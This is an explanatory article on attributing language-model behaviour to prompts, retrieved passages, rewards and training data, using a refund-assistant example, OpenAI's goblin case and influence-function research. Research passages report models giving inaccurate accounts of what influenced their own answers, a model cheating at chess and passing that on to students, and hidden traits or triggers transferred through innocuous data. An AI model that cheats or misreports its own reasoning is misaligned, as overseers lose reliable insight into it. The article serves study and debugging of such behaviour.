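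Faizan and Alharthi call this the citation-influence gap, but the example is weak evidence for it. ProvenAI had no access to probabilities, so it scored each passage by how much the answer's wording and list of citations changed when the passage was removed. The ten scores averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so none of them can be below about 0.65. Removing even the cited document that ProvenAI classed as having little influence must therefore have changed the output a lot. Removing almost any passage seems to have changed the answer's wording, which doesn't mean that the passage affected the model's conclusion about nationality.

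An investigator can avoid this problem by scoring the claim that matters, such as the number of days, instead of the wording. Controlling for length also helps. *Attributing Agent Failures* describes replacing part of an agent's history with harmless text of the same length, and the same method would work for passages. If the refund team replaces the terms for outside sellers with an equally long page about opening hours and the 14-day answer disappears, the page's content was responsible, not the input's length.

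A model can respond differently to the same text depending on where the text appears to come from. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. When replaying a case, the team should keep each passage in the kind of message it originally appeared in, because moving it into the user's question could change its influence.

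### Asking the model what influenced it

It would be much easier to ask the model which part of its input caused the answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how accurate such reports are. In one of their tests, component attribution, they divided a prompt into three parts. They removed each part in turn, asked the question five times, and counted how often the answer differed from the original. Separately, they showed the model the full prompt and asked which part would change its answer most if removed.

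One prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if they placed six pieces a minute between them. The prompt also told the model to give a smaller number than it calculated. The model instead gave the correct answer, one hour, all five times.

| Part removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The size of the puzzle and the speed of each person | 1 of 5 |
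| The request for an answer in hours | 5 of 5 |
| The instruction to give a smaller number | 0 of 5 |

When Zeng and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 which part mattered most, it answered that it was the instruction to give a smaller number. Its explanation was that it would answer 1 without the instruction and a lower number, such as 0.5, with it. This isn't what Opus 4.7 had done, though it is a sensible account of how a model might respond to the prompt.

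Such failures are not typical. Six leading models, tested on 100 examples each, averaged 0.81 out of 1 on component attribution. That score alone doesn't show how well the models can predict their own behavior, because a simple rule can also score well. For example, if a model's answers change in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time.

For this reason, Zeng and colleagues also report a skill score, which subtracts the best simple rule's score from the model's score. A skill of 0 means the model's reports are no better than the rule. Across nine kinds of question about their own behavior, the best of 18 models had an average skill of 0.147, so the models' reports contain only a little information about particular cases.

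Strong models can also be wrong about how a simple change to their input will affect their answers. Zeng and colleagues took an arithmetic problem with the answer 623 and added a false note that pointed to 622. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine out of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked beforehand whether the note would affect them, both predicted it wouldn't. A refund assistant could similarly predict that it would never apply an outside seller's rule to the shop's own goods, yet do so in most of its answers.

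Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that a model has an advantage in explaining its own behavior, even though the computation took place inside it. They trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer, and compared how well the models predicted their own behavior and each other's. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, but in another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. A model's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting its own behavior.

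The refund team can still ask the assistant why it gave the 14-day limit, and ask a different model the same question with the same input. If either cites the terms for outside sellers, the team can remove that page first.

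## Tracing a behavior to training data and rewards

The refund team's tests pointed to both the new prompt and the new model version. The team can edit the prompt, but if support-model-0302 tends to misread which sellers a rule covers, that tendency comes from how the provider trained it. The provider's experiment tracker may list every dataset, setting and random seed in the training run, but even a complete list can't show which of them caused the misreading, because every weight in the model depends on all of the data.

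Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on that batch. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient(batch, old weights)

The gradient depends on the old weights, which all the earlier batches helped to set. Dropping one conversation from the first batch would therefore slightly change every later update.

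When the refund team investigated a single answer, it could rule out 498 of 500 policy pages because the search hadn't returned them. When tracing a behavior to training, the provider can rule out only data that never entered the run. It can also focus on what changed between support-model-0115 and support-model-0302, but that may still include several datasets and settings.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

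In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look alarming because the model used the words in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" was harmless.

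The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which gave the model a particular system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without it:

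(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The refund team grouped its wrong answers in the same way, and in both cases the grouping left more than one explanation. The prompt could have caused some of the goblin mentions without any fault in training. But the mentions seemed to increase with each release, so OpenAI suspected the training for the personality was amplifying them.

That training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, one or more reward signals score its outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

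A slight preference can add up over a long training run. As a simplified example, suppose each round of training raises the odds of a creature word by 10%. A word that initially appears in 1 in 1,000 answers would appear in about 1 in 10 after 50 rounds, because 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures, so that researchers can test explanations of why a trait became more common.

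Because OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, the result can't be due to goblins appearing mostly in high-scoring tasks. But outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward favored the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the outputs would test this. The reward would have made goblins more common whether it favored the word or the playfulness.

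OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other behavior. The similar rise supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because another change in the same run could also have raised both rates.

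The habit of mentioning goblins could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that it bans talk of goblins and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI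 also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could compare the same weights with and without it.

Each step of the investigation relied on a different record:

| Finding | Record that made it possible | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins increased after GPT-5.1 | Responses from before and after the launch | The cause |
| Most came from Nerdy | The personality used for each response | Whether the prompt or the training was responsible |
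| One reward favored them | Training outputs, grouped by task, with a score from each reward | Whether the reward favored the word or a playful style |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | Samples taken during training, with and without the prompt | Whether another change raised both rates |
| Goblins got into later training data | The text of the fine-tuning examples | How much these examples strengthened the habit |

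The separate reward scores were especially important. If OpenAI had kept only each output's total score, it couldn't have seen which reward was responsible.

### What a retraining test would have added

The most direct test would have been to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing. To separate the reward's effect from that of the reused examples, OpenAI would have needed four runs from the same saved weights: one with both, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. Since training is partly random, it would also have had to repeat each run with different seeds.

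OpenAI's fix removed both suspected causes, so a drop in goblins in later models won't show how much each contributed. Because the habit was harmless, it was reasonable to save money by skipping the extra runs needed to separate their effects. If a model had started giving dangerous medical advice, OpenAI would have had more reason to pay for those runs, because it would need to know whether the same reward could cause other problems.

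Researchers outside a company can run such tests only on models with public training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran them on Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers trained further. Developers combine separate datasets for this later training, each meant to teach a particular behavior, but the model can also learn accidental patterns in the data. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It seems to have learned that some ways of asking a question call for a correction.

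Murray and colleagues' tool, TURF, starts from a bad answer and looks for a feature of the question that is linked to the same behavior in the training data. They then changed the training data to test whether the patterns they found caused the behavior. TURF searches only the fine-tuning examples, even though Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning afterwards. It works for habits that begin in those examples and survive the later training, but would be less useful for a habit that begins with a reward, as the goblins apparently did.

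A developer can remove a cause more reliably if it is easy to recognize. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested several ways to keep a model from learning unwanted traits planted in a small part of its training data. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. A filter can find the word "goblin", but no keyword identifies the overfamiliar tone that users first complained about.

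### Estimating influence without retraining

Suppose the provider wants to know which of 100,000 customer conversations taught support-model-0302 to misread the rule. Testing each conversation separately would take 100,000 training runs. Training data attribution tries to estimate the results of such tests from the finished model. The best-known method uses influence functions, which come from statistics:

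I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

- z is a training example, and z′ is the output to explain.
- θ* is the list of the model's weights after training.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one number for each weight.
- H, the Hessian, is a table that shows how each number in the gradient of the average training loss changes when each weight changes. Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how strongly the example pulls on the weights.
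- ᵀ means that the last step multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

A positive score I means that the training example z made the output z′ more likely. With n training examples, removing z should raise the loss on z′ by about I/n.

The calculation is easy to follow for a model with a single weight. Suppose training sets the weight θ to the average of 100 numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 9. If the loss for a number x is ½(θ − x)², its gradient is θ − x and H is 1. To find how the 9 affects the loss on a new number, 10, we calculate

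I = (5 − 10) × 1 × (5 − 9) = 20

so removing the 9 should raise the loss by about 20/100 = 0.20. Actually removing it and taking the average again raises the loss by 0.203.

This calculation is impossible to do exactly for a large language model. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three alternatives. GradSim leaves H out and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it with smaller tables for each layer.

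Even an exact calculation might not predict the result of retraining. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models for that long. The effect of removing one example also depends heavily on the randomness in training. As with duplicate passages in a prompt, removing one of 50 conversations that teach the same mistake may change almost nothing.

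### How accurate the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small models similar to GPT-2. They trained one model on a full collection of texts and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences probably explained the difference. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences at the top.

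The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, reached 100% on those sentences. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35%.

Some of the other highly ranked examples may still have helped the model. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it can teach a model to match a pronoun to a boy. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the models' accuracy on them by less than 4 percentage points, so the models often got the facts right without those sentences.

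Larger models don't clearly make the task easier. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document supporting the fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such failures. They taught a model invented facts, so that only the researchers' own documents could be the source. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. The share found by EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

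One reason is the usual loss, which Yu and colleagues compare with a version based on odds. If the model gives the next token a probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the odds-based loss

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts only one hundredth as much under the usual loss. That token may be the word that states the fact, which the model predicts confidently because it has learned the fact well.

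Yu and colleagues also checked the rankings by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model, and measuring how far its accuracy fell on an existing benchmark of facts. A larger fall means the method had found documents the model needed. Switching to the odds-based loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the fall increased from 30% to 46% when they made the same switch and also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes therefore brought both methods much closer to finding real causes, at least for short factual answers.

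Such checks are rare because retraining takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings, and its retraining check covers just four test samples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

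The provider can still use a ranking to decide what to test. It could remove the 1,000 highest-ranked conversations, retrain from the last weights saved before training on any of them, and compare the result with a run that removes 1,000 random conversations. If only the first run fixes the misreading, the highest-ranked conversations were a cause of it.

A ranking of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples would probably have put the ones with creature words near the top. It wouldn't have shown why earlier models had written so many of those examples, because the ranking wouldn't have included rewards.

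### Finding matching text

Searching the training data for the model's own words is much faster. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

OLMoTrace is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those made up of the rarest words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance using BM25. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training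 data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Thousands of shops may have written "returns within 14 days", and the model could have produced the phrase without any particular one of them. The model could also have learned a rule from pages that word it differently, which an exact search can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem with code. Renaming variables broke up the matches, so OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

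Text matching can still be a good way to choose which documents to investigate. BM25 did well in many of Yu and colleagues' tests because the invented facts used distinctive words. It found the right documents even where most influence methods failed. If a behavior involves an unusual name or a word like "goblin", an investigator should start with a text search and save the more compute-intensive methods for behaviors without a distinctive phrase.

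### Training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, take a different approach and train the model to report which dataset an answer came from. Before training, the developer gives each dataset a tag. The model then sees every example in two versions. One is the ordinary question and answer, while the other has a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimizes

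L = L_standard + β × L_debug

where β sets how much the tagged versions count. After training, the model has two modes. In standard mode, it just answers. If the developer puts the debug marker before the question, it answers and adds a tag.

If support-model had been trained this way, the provider could ask it the headphones question in debug mode. If the answer came with a tag for conversations from an online marketplace, where outside sellers set the rules, the provider would have reason to examine that dataset first.

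Mo and colleagues tested the method with five datasets, covering medical questions, common misconceptions, invented authors, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. On new questions, the model named the right dataset 95.9% of the time when built from Llama-3-8B and 95.7% when built from Qwen-3-8B. A separate classifier with about a billion parameters predicted the dataset from the finished answer slightly more accurately, at 98.0% and 98.6%.

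With Llama, an answer in debug mode took 1.46 seconds, compared with 1.56 seconds for an ordinary answer followed by the classifier. The ordinary answer alone took 0.95 seconds, so debug mode is better suited to investigations than to everyday use.

Mo and colleagues count a tag as correct if it names the dataset that the test question came from, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether that dataset caused the answer. A model could answer a medical question from what it knew before this training and still tag the answer correctly, because it has learned that such questions belong to the medical dataset. Retraining without that dataset would show whether the answer depended on it.

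Training with tags may also make models less capable. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the Llama version scored 52.1%, down from 58.6% for the original model, and the Qwen version scored 68.7%, down from 70.1%. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same five datasets without tags, so some or all of the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself.

The main practical limit is that the developer must choose the tags in advance. Adding them to a finished model would require more training, and the tags can distinguish only groups the developer thought of. If OpenAI had used a single tag for all of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples from earlier models, that tag couldn't have separated the outputs of Nerdy training from the rest. Mo and colleagues got good results with much finer tags, including one for each of 199 invented authors, but they don't know whether the method would work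 with millions of overlapping sources.

### Traits that leave no visible sign

Text searches work only if the training data visibly resembles the behavior. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on what remained. The student also became fonder of owls.

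van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and added a revealing check. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher with a preference from lists written by the same model without one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is the level of guessing. Yet such data can have a large effect. In the most striking example, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers when asked for a preference, compared with 0.06% for a control student.

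The effect is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on data from teachers that favored those animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a change.

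More complex behaviors can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers, and some of the results required training on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text alone.

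Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The teacher and student usually have to come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number lists from an OLMo teacher didn't pass on a preference for cats, dogs or tigers to a Qwen student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a common method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small addition to the weights, and only for some sizes of that addition.

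Nief and colleagues also found that the student usually shows the transferred trait only when tested with the system prompt used in training. In one setup, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but in 12.9% with an empty one, not far above its original 8.9%. This dependence on the prompt makes accidental transfer less likely, but it also means a developer could test a student under one prompt, see nothing unusual, and release it to customers who use another.

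A trait can last through several generations of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned three teacher models to express a love of owls and started a chain of ten students from each, training each student only on numbers generated by the previous model. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the trait. Vo and colleagues had chosen two of the three teachers because more of those models' output passed a filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

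### The lineage of generated data

For data like this, a record of its origin is more useful to an investigator than its content. The number lists in these experiments look ordinary, but a record that a model with an owl prompt wrote them shows which trait to test for. The table lists the suggested minimum record for each generated dataset.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the data, and the original model it came from | Traits pass most easily between copies of the same original model |
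| The system prompt and any other control over its behavior | These can give the writer a trait that its text doesn't show |
| The rewards and datasets used to train that model | A fault in them may affect everything it writes |
| The filters, and the share of outputs that passed | Selection can favor an unintended trait |
| Any generated data that the writer itself learned from | A trait may have started several models earlier |

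With these records, a developer who finds a fault in one model can list every later dataset and model that the fault may have affected. OpenAI first searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for "goblin" and "gremlin", and found raccoons and pigeons only after further investigation. A search by origin could have returned every example written by a model trained with the Nerdy reward, whatever creatures it mentioned, if any.

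Deleting everything on such a list could do more harm than the fault itself if most of a company's generated data comes from one family of models. The company can instead test a sample with the same kind of control that researchers use for subliminal learning. It gives the original prompts to a version of the generating model from before the suspect training, and fine-tunes one copy of the student model on those answers and another on the suspect ones. It then compares the two copies under the system prompts that customers use.

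## When several causes act together

For the refund team, errors in live answers rose most when the new prompt went out, but bisection pointed to the new model. To find out why these results differ, the team runs all eight combinations of the old and new index (R), prompt (P) and model (M) on its test system, using the same 1,000 questions each time. Statisticians call this a full factorial design.

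| Changes present | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| R | 5% |
| P | 4% |
| M | 4% |
| R and P | 5% |
| R and M | 5% |
| P and M | 8% |
| R, P and M | 9% |

One formula reproduces all eight rates, if each letter is 1 when that change is present and 0 when it isn't:

error rate (%) = 4 + R + 4 × P × M

The new index adds 1 point in every combination. Neither the new prompt nor the new model adds any points without the other, but together they add 4. This is an interaction, which means the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

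A plausible explanation is that the new model sometimes applies an outside seller's rule to the shop's own goods. Under the old prompt, it lists exceptions, so its answer gives both limits and explains when each applies. Refunds v12 requires one definite answer, and the new model gives the wrong limit. The old model also gives a single limit under v12, but it gives the right one.

### Why the simpler tests disagree

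If the team had added each change to the old system by itself, the index (R) would have raised errors by 1 point and P and M would have had no effect, which explains only 1 of the 5 points. If the team had removed each change from the new system by itself, errors would have fallen by 1 point without R, 4 without P and 4 without M. These reductions total 9 points, more than the 5-point regression, because removing either P or M ends the same 4-point interaction.

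Bisection attributes the behavior change to whichever of P (the prompt change) and M (the model change) comes later in the order. This is why the test system pointed to the model, while the live answers pointed to the prompt.

The team can measure the interaction from four error rates:

rate with both − rate with P only − rate with M only + rate with neither

This is 8 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 4 points with the old index and 9 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 4 points with the new one, so the index does not affect the interaction.

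Undoing either the prompt change or the model change removes 4 of the 5 points, so the team can keep the new model and rewrite the prompt without deciding which change is the "real" cause.

### Dividing the blame

A company may still want one number for each change, for example to decide which team should pay for the damage. The Shapley value provides one by averaging the change's added effect over all the orders in which the changes could go live. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among its players.

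| Order | R adds | P adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, P, M | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| R, M, P | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| P, R, M | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| P, M, R | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| M, R, P | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| M, P, R | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The averages always add up to the whole effect, here 5 points, so nothing is counted twice. But they don't show how the changes work together. The next table compares the real system with two imaginary ones in which P and M have the same Shapley values. All the error rates are for the old index.

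| How P and M act | P only | M only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction | Drop after undoing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only together | 4% | 4% | 8% | 2 | +4 | 4 points |
| Harmful separately | 6% | 6% | 8% | 2 | 0 | 2 points |
| Either does all the harm | 8% | 8% | 8% | 2 | −4 | None |

A team can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether undoing the prompt change would fix everything or nothing, so it should also report the interaction.

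### When either cause is enough

The last row of the table is a case of overdetermination, in which either of two causes is sufficient on its own. This often happens with documents. Suppose an old help page and an old newsletter both wrongly state that all goods have a 14-day return limit, and the search returns both. The 14-day answer will remain if only one document is removed, so both must be removed to correct it.

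Long documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks that mark where each answer can be found. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions needed a fact that was repeated somewhere the benchmark hadn't marked. The rate was highest for financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements.

They then hid passages from four models that had answered correctly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden, but only 53% did when every known copy was hidden. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct with the marked location hidden but not with every known copy hidden. Testing one location at a time would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. Each model's result is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but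 the differences are large.

The refund team can avoid this mistake by searching the model's input for other passages that state the same limit and removing them as a group. In the same study, an automatic search for copies closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding them all.

Repetition can also produce the opposite pattern, in which one wrong page doesn't change a model's answer but two do. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites one study in which an exact duplicate left accuracy unchanged, and another in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of varied documents. If the help page and newsletter worked like this, removing either would fix the answer. To distinguish the two patterns, the team needs to test the model with both documents, with each one alone, and with neither.

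### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The team has been asking whether the outcome would have differed without a given factor. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If two documents would each have produced the outcome alone, neither counts as a cause under this test. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001) defines actual causation in a way that handles such cases. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome depends on it after certain other things have been changed. If the newsletter weren't there, removing the help page would change the answer, so the help page is a cause, and the newsletter is too by the same argument. The definition also limits which changes an investigator may imagine.

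Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor makes a difference. The help page scores 1/2 because it needs one other change, removing the newsletter. The newsletter also scores 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each person who voted for the winner of a 6–5 election scores 1, because switching that one vote would have reversed the result. After an 11–0 win, each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch first.

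This score distinguishes two situations that Shapley values don't. If a question fails only when P and M are both new, each change scores 1, because undoing either one fixes the answer. The two documents score only 1/2 each. But the scores don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't be used to divide the effect among its causes.

These scores can also hide differences in importance. Suppose page C causes the wrong answer by itself, while pages A and B cause it only together. To fix the answer, the team must remove C and either A or B. All three pages score 1/2, although only C is part of every fix. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism and proposes a Shapley-style value that counts every group a factor belongs to. In this example, it would give C 2/3 and A and B 1/6 each.

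Sometimes a second sufficient cause is present but never acts. Suppose the assistant checks a store of saved answers and searches the policy pages only if it finds nothing there. The saved answer gives 14 days, and a search would have returned the faulty help page. Deleting the saved answer leaves the customer with the same wrong limit, just as deleting one of two documents did. But the help page played no part in the original answer, because the search never ran.

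*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) handles such cases by letting an investigator hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. If the search stays switched off, as it actually was, deleting the saved answer removes the 14-day limit, so the saved answer is the cause. Under this definition, the help page and newsletter in the earlier example are each only part of a single cause.

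A trace can settle the saved-answer case because the harness logs whether the search ran. When two passages are in the same model call, no log can show which one the model used, and Yuan, Yao and colleagues point out that hiding one or both can't show it either. The shop should correct both sources in either case, since the unused one could cause the next wrong answer.

### Looking for sets of repairs

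An investigator who wants to fix a failure can list the smallest sets of repairs that work. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song et al., 2026) calls the complete list a minimal repair family. P and M cause harm only together, so undoing either one is enough, and the family contains two sets, {undo P} and {undo M}. Each of the two documents is sufficient to cause the failure by itself, so both must be removed, and the family contains one set, {remove the help page and the newsletter}.

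The method tries single repairs first, then pairs. It uses a graph of which messages fed into which steps to skip pairs that can't have combined to cause the failure. On 90 simulated failures, it found every complete family with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for trying all single repairs and pairs. Picking the two messages with the highest Shapley values gave the complete family in only a third of the cases. That approach always returned a pair, even when either repair alone was enough.

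The method needs a record with few missing links. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the links in the graph, the share of complete families fell from 100% to 55%, because a missing link can remove a true cause from the search. The method also needs a correct version of every faulty message. Li and colleagues had these because they planted the faults, but a team investigating a real failure would have to write them.

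*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested single and joint repairs on payment software that loses money when messages arrive late or not at all. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in all 126 cases where two faults were harmful only together, but in none of the 70 where either fault alone was enough to cause the loss. Searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss identified the cause in every case. The payment programs followed fixed rules, so each set of repairs needed only one replay, whereas a language model would need more.

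### How common interactions are

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components: tools, planning, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require several facts. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

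| Parts switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 |
| All five | 0.210 |

Reasoning and reflection each lowered the score by about 0.07 when added to tools. With both added, the agent scored 0.271, compared with the roughly 0.145 expected from adding their separate effects. An engineer who tested them separately and added the effects would have overestimated the harm of using them together.

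Liu's other results suggest that such effects are less important overall. A formula that adds up the five separate effects predicted left-out combinations better than one that also includes an interaction for every pair. The estimate for the interaction among tools, reasoning and reflection is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352. The interference also faded in stronger models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, tools alone scored 32% higher than all five parts together in repeated tests, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 there was almost no difference.

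Lukassen and colleagues built CAFE to make factorial experiments easier. A developer lists the options for each component, and CAFE runs every combination on the same questions. It then fits a statistical model with an effect for each option and each pair of options. A team looking for the cause of a regression could list the old and new versions of each component as the options.

The CAFE experiment tested 18 combinations of components on 50 questions, which gave 900 answers. It confirmed that better retrieval helped the smallest model more than the largest (p = 0.002), a difference that testing one component at a time can't reveal. Better retrieval probably helped the smallest model more because even a small model can copy an answer from the right passage.

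Lukassen and colleagues also checked whether CAFE reports effects that don't exist. They included a dummy step that returned every answer unchanged, and CAFE found no effect from it. When they shuffled the scores 500 times, CAFE reported a significant effect 4.9% of the time, almost exactly the 5% expected by chance.

Edits to an agent's instructions and settings may interact more strongly. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five replacements in a simulated telecom support agent, including a different support procedure, a reworded prompt and a changed tool setting. For each of 220 tasks, the replacements were introduced one at a time in two random orders. In 11% of cases, a replacement changed whether the agent completed the task when made by itself, compared with 31% when made alongside others. In 472 of 1,100 combinations of task and replacement, the effect had a different sign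 in the two orders. Some of these differences may be noise, since each order had only two repetitions.

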